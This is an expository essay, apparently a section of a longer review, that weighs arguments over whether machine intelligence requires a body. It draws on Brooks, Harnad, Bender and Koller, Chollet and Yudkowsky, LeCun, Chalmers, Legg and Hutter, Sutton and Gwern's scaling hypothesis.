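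His robot Allen worked this way. Its lowest layer of control treated each sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to choose a direction. A second layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third steered towards distant places. The lower layers often pushed the robot off course, so the third layer measured how far the robot had actually travelled and corrected the heading.

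Brooks's method works well for whatever is in front of the sensors. But planning next week's train journey, or working out whether a collapsed bridge would have held with thicker cables, requires thinking about things no sensor can detect. According to Ma and Narayanan, Brooks partly allowed for this in 1991, when he treated internal models as optimisations that make intelligence practical, and only perception and action as essential.

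*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a recent statement of the embodied view, emphasizes a closed loop of perceiving, thinking and acting. It holds that an agent gains knowledge by exploring and handling things, within the limits of its body and the laws of physics, and that installing a large model on a robot is not enough. But a software agent that reruns a program to check whether a repair worked is also in such a loop, so the argument supports the need for interaction. It supports the need for a physical body only where the surroundings are physical, which is the physical-skill claim.

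Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because language, expertise and reasoning arrived so late and so quickly, he inferred that they must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". Moving and sensing, which took far longer to evolve, would then be the harder problem.

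The dates fit this conclusion less well than Brooks suggests. About 84 per cent of the time since the first cells passed before fish appeared, so most of it went into cells and simple organisms. Brooks also mentions an opposite interpretation, that symbols may be the key invention because progress sped up once they appeared. On this view, researchers can start with symbols. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. But a mobile robot's job is physical, so this is again evidence for the claim about physical skill. Reasoning need not depend on sensing and moving, even if they are harder to build than reasoning is. Programs could play good chess long before robots could cross a cluttered room, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

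### Dictionaries and an octopus

Brooks wanted a machine's representations to be grounded because he thought it would work better. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that without grounding they would not mean anything. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more definitions, and the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

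1. A symbol means something to a system only if it is connected to what it stands for, and not just to other symbols.
2. In a purely symbolic system, symbols are connected only to other symbols.
3. The symbols in such a system therefore mean nothing to it, whatever they mean to the people who read its output.

A symbol can get its meaning from other symbols that are already connected to things. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description. Harnad thought the senses had to supply the first connections, but Ma and Narayanan think a digital environment can supply them too. For example, an agent that deletes a file can check whether the file is still there, which connects the word "deleted" to something besides other words.

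Whether text alone can provide grounding is more controversial. Ma and Narayanan say the sceptical answer is the most widely accepted, but they also cite Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that text-only models can acquire meanings that connect to things outside language. One reason to think so is that people wrote the text, and what they wrote about lemons depended on lemons. A language model's symbols would then be indirectly connected to the world through people who had handled lemons, and the second premise would be false.

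According to Bakshi, Harnad argued in 2024 that training a model on images as well as text merely exchanges a Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one, because the images also reach the model as encoded data. But if encoding ruled out grounding, human sight would fail too, since the optic nerve also carries encoded signals. Harnad therefore needs another difference between an eye and a camera. The obvious candidate is that a person who sees a lemon can pick it up, but that relies on interaction, which a simulated body might also provide. The grounding argument supports the developmental claim only for a learner that has no other connection to the world.

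Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, without ever seeing the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the islander meets an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, it cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

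The argument depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as human, gives their definition as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. On this definition, a learner that receives only the expressions cannot learn meaning, because it has no evidence of what speakers intend. The overview also describes a more generous position, in which language models have "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without grounded understanding.

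Bender and Koller's octopus story has proved a poor prediction of how language models behave. They asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a question about a bear and some sticks, and got useless answers. Current models give sensible advice, but they learned from what thousands of people have written about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. Their good advice does not refute the claim about meaning, because by Bender and Koller's definition a system could give perfect advice without understanding any of it.

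The story does not support any of the four claims about bodies. The octopus has a body, and it fails because it has never seen what the islanders are talking about. A camera on the beach would help it more than any change to its limbs.

### Brain, body and culture

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He was disputing the idea that an AI slightly better than people could redesign itself and rapidly become far more intelligent than they are. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus, he wrote, might never learn to control eight arms, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He added that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and that people with very high IQs do not achieve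 proportionally more than others. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output.

According to this argument, enlarging a brain while everything else stays fixed would bring diminishing returns. This does not rule out a mind without a body.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet point by point in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His most important objection is that although any learner needs some experience of a new body or a new problem, it may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter.

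He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of heads on the next flip as:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates a coin's chance of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. The estimate is 1/2 before the first flip and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble a much cruder rule that always answers 73 per cent, in which case it could never adapt to eight arms. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with a head start of 72 heads and 26 tails, which also begins at 73 per cent but can learn. If the coin really came up heads 7 per cent of the time, 1,000 flips would typically bring the estimate down to 143/1,100, or 13 per cent. Similarly, a brain adapted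 to one body might learn to control another, but slowly.

The coin example also counters Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Laplace's rule would be useless if the past gave no clue to the future. In a world with regularities, it can adapt to a coin with any bias, while the fixed rule suits only one bias, so Laplace's rule is more general in a sense that matters in practice. Yudkowsky argues that people are more general than octopuses in the same sense, because they can walk on the Moon even though evolution never prepared them for it.

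He also asks why Chollet's reasoning would not rule out people being much cleverer than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings. Chollet could not explain the difference by human culture alone. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned language as children do, so the brain must contribute a good deal.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. It shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited culture. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can gain experience of it quickly and easily. Nobody has a perfect simulator for a disease or a national economy, and a larger brain would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Chollet's argument therefore works best as support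 for the cost claim, if that claim is extended from bodies to all experience.

Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never produced wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful steps leads to them, but engineers build cars and skyscrapers. The time evolution took to produce something, as in Brooks's dates, is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to design.

### Whether internet data is "worldlike"

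In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), the essayist Venkatesh Rao uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for conscious experience, that there is "something it is like" to be a creature. Rao argues that this is true exactly when there is something the world is like to that creature. In his account, an infant's confused sensations gradually settle into a self and a world because they come from a real world with a consistent structure. Things within reach have three dimensions, clouds and distant mountains look almost flat, and the nearer view changes predictably as the child moves. Rao considers text and images scraped from the internet not "worldlike" because they lack this structure. He concludes that no self or world can form in a system trained on them, and that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3.

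If the premises are right, they support a conclusion about experience, not about ability. Rao tries to extend it to ability because his target is the fear of superintelligent machines. He argues that intelligence must belong to something that has experience, so a superintelligent GPT makes no more sense than a superintelligent shade of blue. But earlier in the essay he uses a salamander to show that experience has little or nothing to do with how intelligent a creature is. If so, a machine could lack experience and still be extremely capable. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess whether or not it had experience.

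Rao thinks people misread feats like looking many moves ahead in chess. He writes that a printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, so the number of moves doesn't measure intelligence. But a chess program responds to whatever its opponent does, while a printed timetable can't adjust when roadworks close a street.

The premise about data is doubtful too. The internet includes data about the physical world, such as photographs of harbours and readings from weather stations and seismographs. This data is far less orderly than what an infant sees, which could make learning from it slower but does not prove that nothing coherent can be learned.

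Rao does not insist on a robot body either. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, whose whole world was a board game. If a body did turn out to be necessary, engineers could build one. A commenter on the essay asks whether Rao thinks that nobody will ever train an AI in a robot body, or that such an AI would not want to harm people, or could not. The commenter expects such minds eventually to run a hundred times faster than a human brain and to copy themselves. Rao's argument gives some support to the developmental claim as applied to experience, but very little to any claim about what machines can do.

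### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun also contrasts a child's data with a language model's, but he compares the amounts. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun allows each fibre one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

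Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. At four bytes each, they come to 6 × 10^13 bytes, about half as much data as the child has seen. Someone reading eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read it all. LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence in a machine, because children learn so much through sight, which provides more information than text.

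The comparison depends heavily on the choice of model. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the same four bytes per token, that is 1.4 × 10^14 bytes, more than the child's total, so text would already have caught up if the number of bytes were what mattered.

Bytes are a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's estimate, as many as in about 12,000 novels. LeCun has replied that repetition is useful, because a learner can't predict anything from a signal that has no regularities. That is a fair point, but if much of the signal is repetition, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much the child has learned. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, and they still learn to talk and reason.

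The strongest objection to using these figures to argue for a body is that video can supply the same number of bytes. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. LeCun makes this comparison himself, and he has long worked on systems that learn by predicting what happens next in a video. His argument is against relying on text. It would support the cost claim only if a learner learned more per byte from data it gathered by moving around than from recordings made by someone else.

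### Repairing a car, untying a knot

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that a machine must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food to count as generally intelligent. Video shows what happens when someone unties a knot, but a system without hands still cannot untie one. Othello is a game of symbols, so two people can play it entirely with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. Language models only manipulate symbols, so Spiegel expects that enlarging them, or joining them to separate models for images and actions, will not produce human-level intelligence in the near term.

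The conclusion depends largely on the definition of intelligence. Spiegel's examples support the claim about physical skill, but a machine that cannot untie a knot might still match a good lawyer or mathematician.

Spiegel also makes an argument that would apply to lawyers and mathematicians. Training a model to predict the next word favours whatever predicts it most easily, which may be shortcuts rather than a model of the world. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because they know how big both things are, but a language model could reject the sentence as a kind of grammatical error, having learned that "apple" can go in "fridge" but not the reverse. Spiegel cites a network trained on Othello moves that learned rules such as "if B4 has not come up before A4, B4 is empty", which are not true of every game.

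But shortcuts are not always easier to learn. With 10,000 nouns there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and a separate rule for each pair would take far more storage than one approximate size for each noun. A network trained to predict many different sentences might therefore do better by representing size. Experiments can test which of the two a model has learned, because shortcuts should fail on unfamiliar cases.

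Spiegel's practical point about data is harder to answer. Text and images had accumulated on the internet before anyone trained large models on them, but no comparable stock of data exists for bodies in action. This shortage matters most for physical skills, which it makes expensive to learn by scaling. It therefore supports the cost claim, though collecting enough data could overcome the problem.

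### Minds that grew up in bodies

Melanie Mitchell listed the idea that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in AI research. She pointed to evidence that human thought is closely tied to the body, emotion and culture, and doubted that anyone could separate pure reason from them. Bakshi reviews some of the same evidence. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson took metaphors such as "grasping an idea" and "prices going up" as signs that the mind builds abstract concepts from bodily experience. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that patients who had lost access to the bodily signals that accompany feelings made consistently poor decisions, even though they could still reason logically.

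This evidence shows how human minds develop and work. It supports the developmental claim for humans, but other kinds of mind might work differently. Language models, for example, can learn from text that prices go up without any physical experience of climbing. Damasio's patients suggest that a decision-maker needs some way of telling good outcomes from bad, which the body helps to provide in people. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a very difficult long-term goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could serve the same purpose. Their example, the software agent that must earn a set sum of money by a deadline, is imaginary, so their reply shows only that the necessity claim does not follow from the evidence about people.

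Some researchers still argue that intelligence requires a body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They count simulated bodies, which weakens the claim. Their main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But these agents are all animals with a common ancestor, so they are closer to one example than to many. An ability found only in agents with bodies also may not depend on having one, since only people could add up a column of figures before mechanical calculators were invented in the seventeenth century.

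Their other reason is that animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees count as intelligent if intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. That definition almost requires a body. They also suggest that language models may already have "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. No test could tell the two apart unless the actual kind can do something the simulated kind cannot.

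Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who took part in the workshop, avoids this difficulty by separating two goals. One is a system that knows more than any person and does work through software tools. He thinks developers are already building such systems, and he does not require them to have a body. The other is a human-like mind that keeps learning from its own life, sets its own goals and needs some form of embodiment for grounding. On this view, a system could do most human work without a body.

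Bakshi, a critic of scaling, concludes that the claim that intelligence needs a body "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi defends the more moderate position that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that a system cannot get from linguistic training alone. This leaves open whether pictures, video or software tools could supply those structures, and whether a machine could reach the human level without them. To test this position, researchers would have to name one of the structures in advance, together with an ability that depends on it, and then see whether systems trained only on text ever acquire that ability.

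## Arguments that computation and data are enough

Many people who think a machine can be intelligent without a body start from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from damage and makes a creature flinch and avoid the cause. Ma and Narayanan trace the version common in AI research to Newell and Simon. They describe it as the belief that intelligence is complex information processing, regardless of what does the processing or what the symbols stand for.

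### The body as a source of input

Applied to bodies, functionalism suggests a short argument:

1. A system is intelligent because of how it turns inputs and memories into decisions.
2. A body affects this process only by supplying inputs.
3. Anything else that supplied the same inputs would therefore do as well as a body.

A functionalist can accept the first premise and reject the second. If the process that matters runs from the brain to the hand to the frying pan and back, then the hand is part of it. Functionalism would then imply only that an artificial or simulated hand could replace the real one.

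The phrase "the same inputs" also raises a difficulty, because a recording, such as the ones of infants proposed at Santa Fe, does not change with what the learner does. A learner that acts for itself would need physical or simulated surroundings that respond to its actions. Functionalism gives a good reason to think that intelligence requires no particular material, but it does not settle which computation produces intelligence or whether enlarging today's networks would ever lead to that computation.

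### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* they turn this definition into a formula. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

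An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
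- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra digit.
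- Σ means "add up", and Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-digit program has about one-millionth. Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is best. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

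*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of two agents can reverse if the programs are written for a different kind of computer, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubt about whether environments have correct weights applies here too.

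Legg and Hutter's formula requires an agent to receive observations and rewards and send actions, but these can travel over any channel, so a body is only one of many possible interfaces. Their examples of agents include a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. However, they criticise tests that only require predicting the next item in a series, because success in the world takes more than passive prediction.

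Under this definition, a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards would outscore Deep Blue, because it would earn some reward in many environments, while Deep Blue would earn it only in chess. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain specialises in signals from human senses. An office presumably takes a very long program to describe, so it would count for very little in the score, and a machine could outscore every human while being unable to do a clerk's job.

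An ideal agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, and works out which action leads to the most reward over all possible futures. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment, and even if *K* were known, the remaining calculation would take far too long. AIXI therefore shows nothing about how much computation a real machine would need. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how much computation an agent uses, and would accept one that looks up its answers in an impossibly large table, provided that it succeeds.

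If their definition is right, the necessity claim is false, because the formula doesn't refer to a body. But anyone who holds the necessity claim will reject the definition for that reason. The definition does not affect the cost claim.

### Could a mind without senses think?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. The philosopher Avicenna proposed a similar thought experiment in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he felt nothing. Avicenna was sure that the man would still affirm his own existence.

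Chalmers starts with arithmetic, where a pure thinker might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof is to assume that a finite list contains every prime, multiply them all together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. No step depends on having seen or touched anything. It is less clear whether a pure thinker could do geometry, because people may need a sense of space for it.

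A pure thinker could apparently also think about itself. "I think, therefore I am" uses the ideas of self, thought, existence and inference, and none of these seems to come from the senses. Chalmers suggests that if a pure thinker could observe its own thoughts, it might notice patterns in them and develop a small science to explain them. It could even speculate that something outside it was causing them.

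Chalmers reasons that a thing we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. There might be one here, because thinking could have a hidden nature that involves the senses, just as water can't exist without hydrogen even though someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of it. He considers theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or movement, and for each he finds much better evidence that it holds for some thinking than for all thinking. For example, what red looks like may be part of the concept of red, but the number two has no look that could be part of its concept.

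Chalmers calls this an overview and does not claim that it is decisive. It is a fairly strong argument against the necessity claim, because defenders would have to explain how the proof about primes depends on a body. But it shows only that such a mind is possible, not how to make one. He thinks that a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think.

A pure thinker would also fall far short of human-level intelligence. It could not fully understand "red", "loud" or "dancing", and it could not think about water or Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to them. It could hardly trace a billing error, because it would never receive a bill. Chalmers therefore describes a second being that can also read and write. When it reads that Obama came from Hawaii and became president, it can start to think about him, much as people think about historical figures they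 never met. It is connected to him through other people, some of whom have met him. Chalmers compares language models to this second being but does not claim that they think.

He also asks whether senses improve thinking about non-sensory matters. OpenAI tested its 2023 model GPT-4 with and without training on images, and the two versions scored about the same on exams such as those for law school. This is some evidence that training on images adds little to work done in words. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and both were trained on an enormous amount of text written by people who could see.

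### Four properties and a software agent

Ma and Narayanan use their five definitions of intelligence to derive four properties that an intelligent agent needs. They argue that an agent can have each of these properties without a body.

Their first property is motivation. To pursue a goal, an agent has to rank some situations above others. Statistics about which symbols follow which contain no such ranking, so motivation needs grounding in something outside the symbols, such as people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. The second property, prediction, does not need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone.

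The third property is an understanding of causes, which an agent gains by acting and seeing what changes. The fourth is learning from experience, which combines a way to tell good results from bad with a way to get more of the good ones. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human. They also cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is a poor example because it learned from shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories.

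These properties come in degrees. AlphaZero arguably has all four within a board game, since it tries to win, predicts how play will go, finds out what its moves lead to and improves with practice. If that is enough for intelligence, intelligence does not require a body, but human-level intelligence might still require one. Finding each property in some system also does not prove that a single system could combine them across nearly all cognitive tasks.

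Their imagined software agent, which tries to earn a set sum by a deadline, is meant to show such a combination. They claim that the agent, "if implemented optimally", could complete tasks as complex as those its human helper could manage. But they assume much of what they need to prove by specifying an optimal implementation. They also assume that computation and energy cost almost nothing, so the example is not evidence against the claim that doing without a body is expensive.

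Ma and Narayanan concede that they expect machine intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world would be very hard to build. That conclusion would follow if an agent had to learn everything from such an environment, but an agent that starts from a written record of the physical world may not need one nearly as rich or consistent.

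These proponents also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. They argue that intelligence does not require this intuition, because intelligence means mastering one's own environment, and a digital agent's environment has no falling objects. But some office work requires reasoning about physical events. For example, an insurance clerk should be suspicious of a report that a ladder slid uphill. To match people at cognitive tasks, a disembodied system therefore needs at least enough physical understanding to follow what people write about.

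### What the record of scaling supports

None of these arguments shows that engineers could build such a system by adding computation. The best-known argument that they could draws on the history of the field. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers keep building in what they know because it helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning on much bigger computers, a lesson that is bitter because the winning method is seldom the one researchers liked.

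His examples come from four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

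This is good evidence about how to use computers but much weaker evidence about whether intelligence needs a body. A robot that learned to walk by trial and error, with a huge computer and no built-in theory of walking, would follow Sutton's advice fully while still depending on a body. The winners also used new methods as well as more computation, so the record does not show that enlarging a fixed design is enough to succeed. The lesson does bear on Bakshi's view that bodily experience gives the mind structures it cannot get from language. Sutton thinks researchers should not build in ideas of space or objects, because a good learner will discover them, but this leaves open whether it can discover them from text.

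The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published after OpenAI announced GPT-3 that year. The essay distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. According to the strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can simply train larger and larger copies, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, with computation helping them search.

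GPT-3 was the main evidence for this view. It had a similar design to GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters. After seeing a few examples, it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams. Gwern had expected the gains to fade at about 100 billion parameters, but they continued at GPT-3's 175 billion.

Gwern follows a model through its training to explain why predicting text might lead to intelligence. A model that guesses at random among 256 possible characters needs 8 bits to specify each one. Learning how common each letter is cuts this to about 5, and learning words and phrases brings it towards 2. People need only about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, the model must get rarer and harder things right, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits a character on average, but readers notice immediately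 when the choice is wrong. Gwern concludes that perfect prediction would require real understanding.

That may be true of perfect prediction, but a model could match the human average at prediction without being perfect. It might have memorised more names and quotations than anyone alive, but lose that advantage by making reasoning errors that no person would make. Gwern lists other doubts: there might not be enough text in the world, the model might only memorise facts and never learn to reason, or the argument might be like AIXI, which solves the problem only in theory.

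A scaling law gives some idea of the price. The one Gwern uses for GPT-3 measures the error per token, where *C* is the computation used in training:

error = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

The unit of *C* is a petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the error by only about a tenth, so a thousand times as much would reduce it by 28 per cent, to 1.24. The formula cannot hold forever, because the error it predicts approaches zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. It also doesn't show which abilities come with a given error. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

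The scaling hypothesis is compatible with giving an AI a body. Gwern describes intelligence as simple units and learning algorithms applied to "diverse experiences" on a huge scale, which could include a robot's experiences. He expects models to learn a lot from text because people's writing depends on logic, causes and objects that continue to exist when nobody is looking, so a model has to learn about these to predict what people write.

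### Experience instead of imitation

Sutton has since argued that imitating people will not be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that training on human text has produced remarkably general systems. But they think high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain theorems and technologies nobody has discovered. They therefore propose that agents produce their own data by acting and observing the results. This is close to the position of *The Bitter Lesson*, because Sutton already wanted machines that could make discoveries, and human text stores discoveries people have already made.

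Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

Silver and Sutton want feedback to come from results as well. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, but someone who has eaten the cake can say how it tastes. If an agent learns only from the expert's guesses, it will never find a good recipe that the expert underrates. They argue that the same is true in science. An agent trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned like Newton, but it would have needed new observations to get further. Without new observations, they warn, an agent becomes an "echo chamber"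 of what people already know.

The claim goes too far for mathematics, where a system can discover something new by reasoning from what is already known, but it is more convincing for chemistry or medicine. However, it supports the need for interaction, which can be digital. Their agents might read environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Whether an agent with such an arm has a body depends partly on how "body" is defined, since any other program could use the same arm.

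The time it takes to gain experience also varies. A computer can check proofs quickly and in parallel, but a health adviser has to wait to see whether its patient sleeps better. If each trial took a day, 100 million trials would take about 274,000 years one after another, or 274 years with a thousand running at once. Silver and Sutton note that earlier programs that learned by trial and error mastered many simulated games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that combine this kind of learning with the generality of language models to make that progress.

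### Counting the body as extra computation

Some theorists of embodied cognition hold that thinking takes place partly outside the brain, as when a child counts on her fingers or a student working on a geometry problem turns the paper and traces lines in the air. If they are right, a computer that matched only the brain's processing would not match all of a person's thinking.

Defenders of scaling sometimes reply that counting the contribution of the body and its surroundings would delay human-level machines but not rule them out. Even if that contribution multiplied the brain's computing power by 100, Moravec's estimate for the human brain would rise from 100 million MIPS to 10 billion. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow a hundredfold in about 13 years.

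A factor of 100 is probably more than enough if the help from outside the brain is mainly memory. With 86 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 4 bytes per connection, the brain would store 344 trillion bytes. A page of notes holds a few thousand bytes, and a raised hand holds a few bits. A computer can replace both with very little memory.

The computation saved by a body's mechanics is harder to estimate. The coffee grounds in Winfield's gripper settle around an object without anyone calculating where each grain should go. Simulating them might take far more computation than controlling an ordinary mechanical hand, and nobody knows whether a factor of 100 would cover everything a body does in this way. But a system without hands doesn't need to run such a simulation unless it has to predict how the grip would turn out.

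More computation cannot replace a body when the body's contribution is information. A photograph of a sealed parcel does not show whether it contains books or feathers. Someone who lifts the parcel can tell at once, but analyzing the photograph with a hundred times the computation would not help. The missing information is the parcel's weight, which a set of scales or a delivery note could provide as well as an arm.

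Bodies also allow experiments. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that being able to choose its own inputs may only make a machine more efficient, since a disembodied program could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough dataset. Scaling can make up for the lack of a body here if the data includes the recorded results of other people's experiments. For example, barometers fall before storms, but a million more records of falling barometers would not show whether the barometer causes the storm. One record of somebody pushing the needle down on a fine day, with no storm afterwards, would be far more useful.

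Beaulieu and Kriegman think living bodies have abilities that machines lack: they build and repair themselves, and over time they can develop senses for things they could not detect before. However much computation an image classifier has, it will never become sensitive to temperature unless its designers provide for it, even if that would improve its results. Most robots lack these abilities too, and Beaulieu and Kriegman accept that a program unable to move through space could be more embodied than a walking robot. Their argument is a reason to doubt that scaling a fixed design will produce everything that life does. It is a weaker reason to doubt that scaling will produce human-level intelligence, because people mostly extend their senses by building instruments, and a software agent could in principle connect itself to a thermometer.

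### Borrowed bodies

The main objection to nearly all the evidence from language models is that the models depend on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text. Those people learned that ice melts and ladders slip by living in the physical world, and then wrote it down. Chalmers accepts something close to this when he says that text about sensory matters gives a language model indirect sensory grounding.

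A model that can learn what it needs from human writing doesn't need a body of its own, either during training or afterwards. This holds even if, as critics object, the writers needed bodies to gain that knowledge. It may be all that matters to an engineer who wants a machine to do clerical work, because the writing already exists.

According to the objection, computation could not have produced the same result in a world where nobody had ever had a body. The objection is also a reason to expect gaps wherever people have left no record, as with a practised driver's feel for when to change gear. Video and measurements of force could record some of this, but a system that learned from them would still be relying on people with bodies.

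An ability that relies on knowledge taken from others is still a real ability. Most people know that Antarctica is cold without having been there, and a doctor prescribes penicillin without repeating the experiments. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* counts embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements, but attributes those achievements largely to communities that share knowledge through writing. Unlike a language model, a person who reads about Antarctica has felt cold before. To show that this difference limits language models, critics would have to find tasks that can be done in words, on which people succeed because of their own experience and models continue to fail however much text they are trained on.

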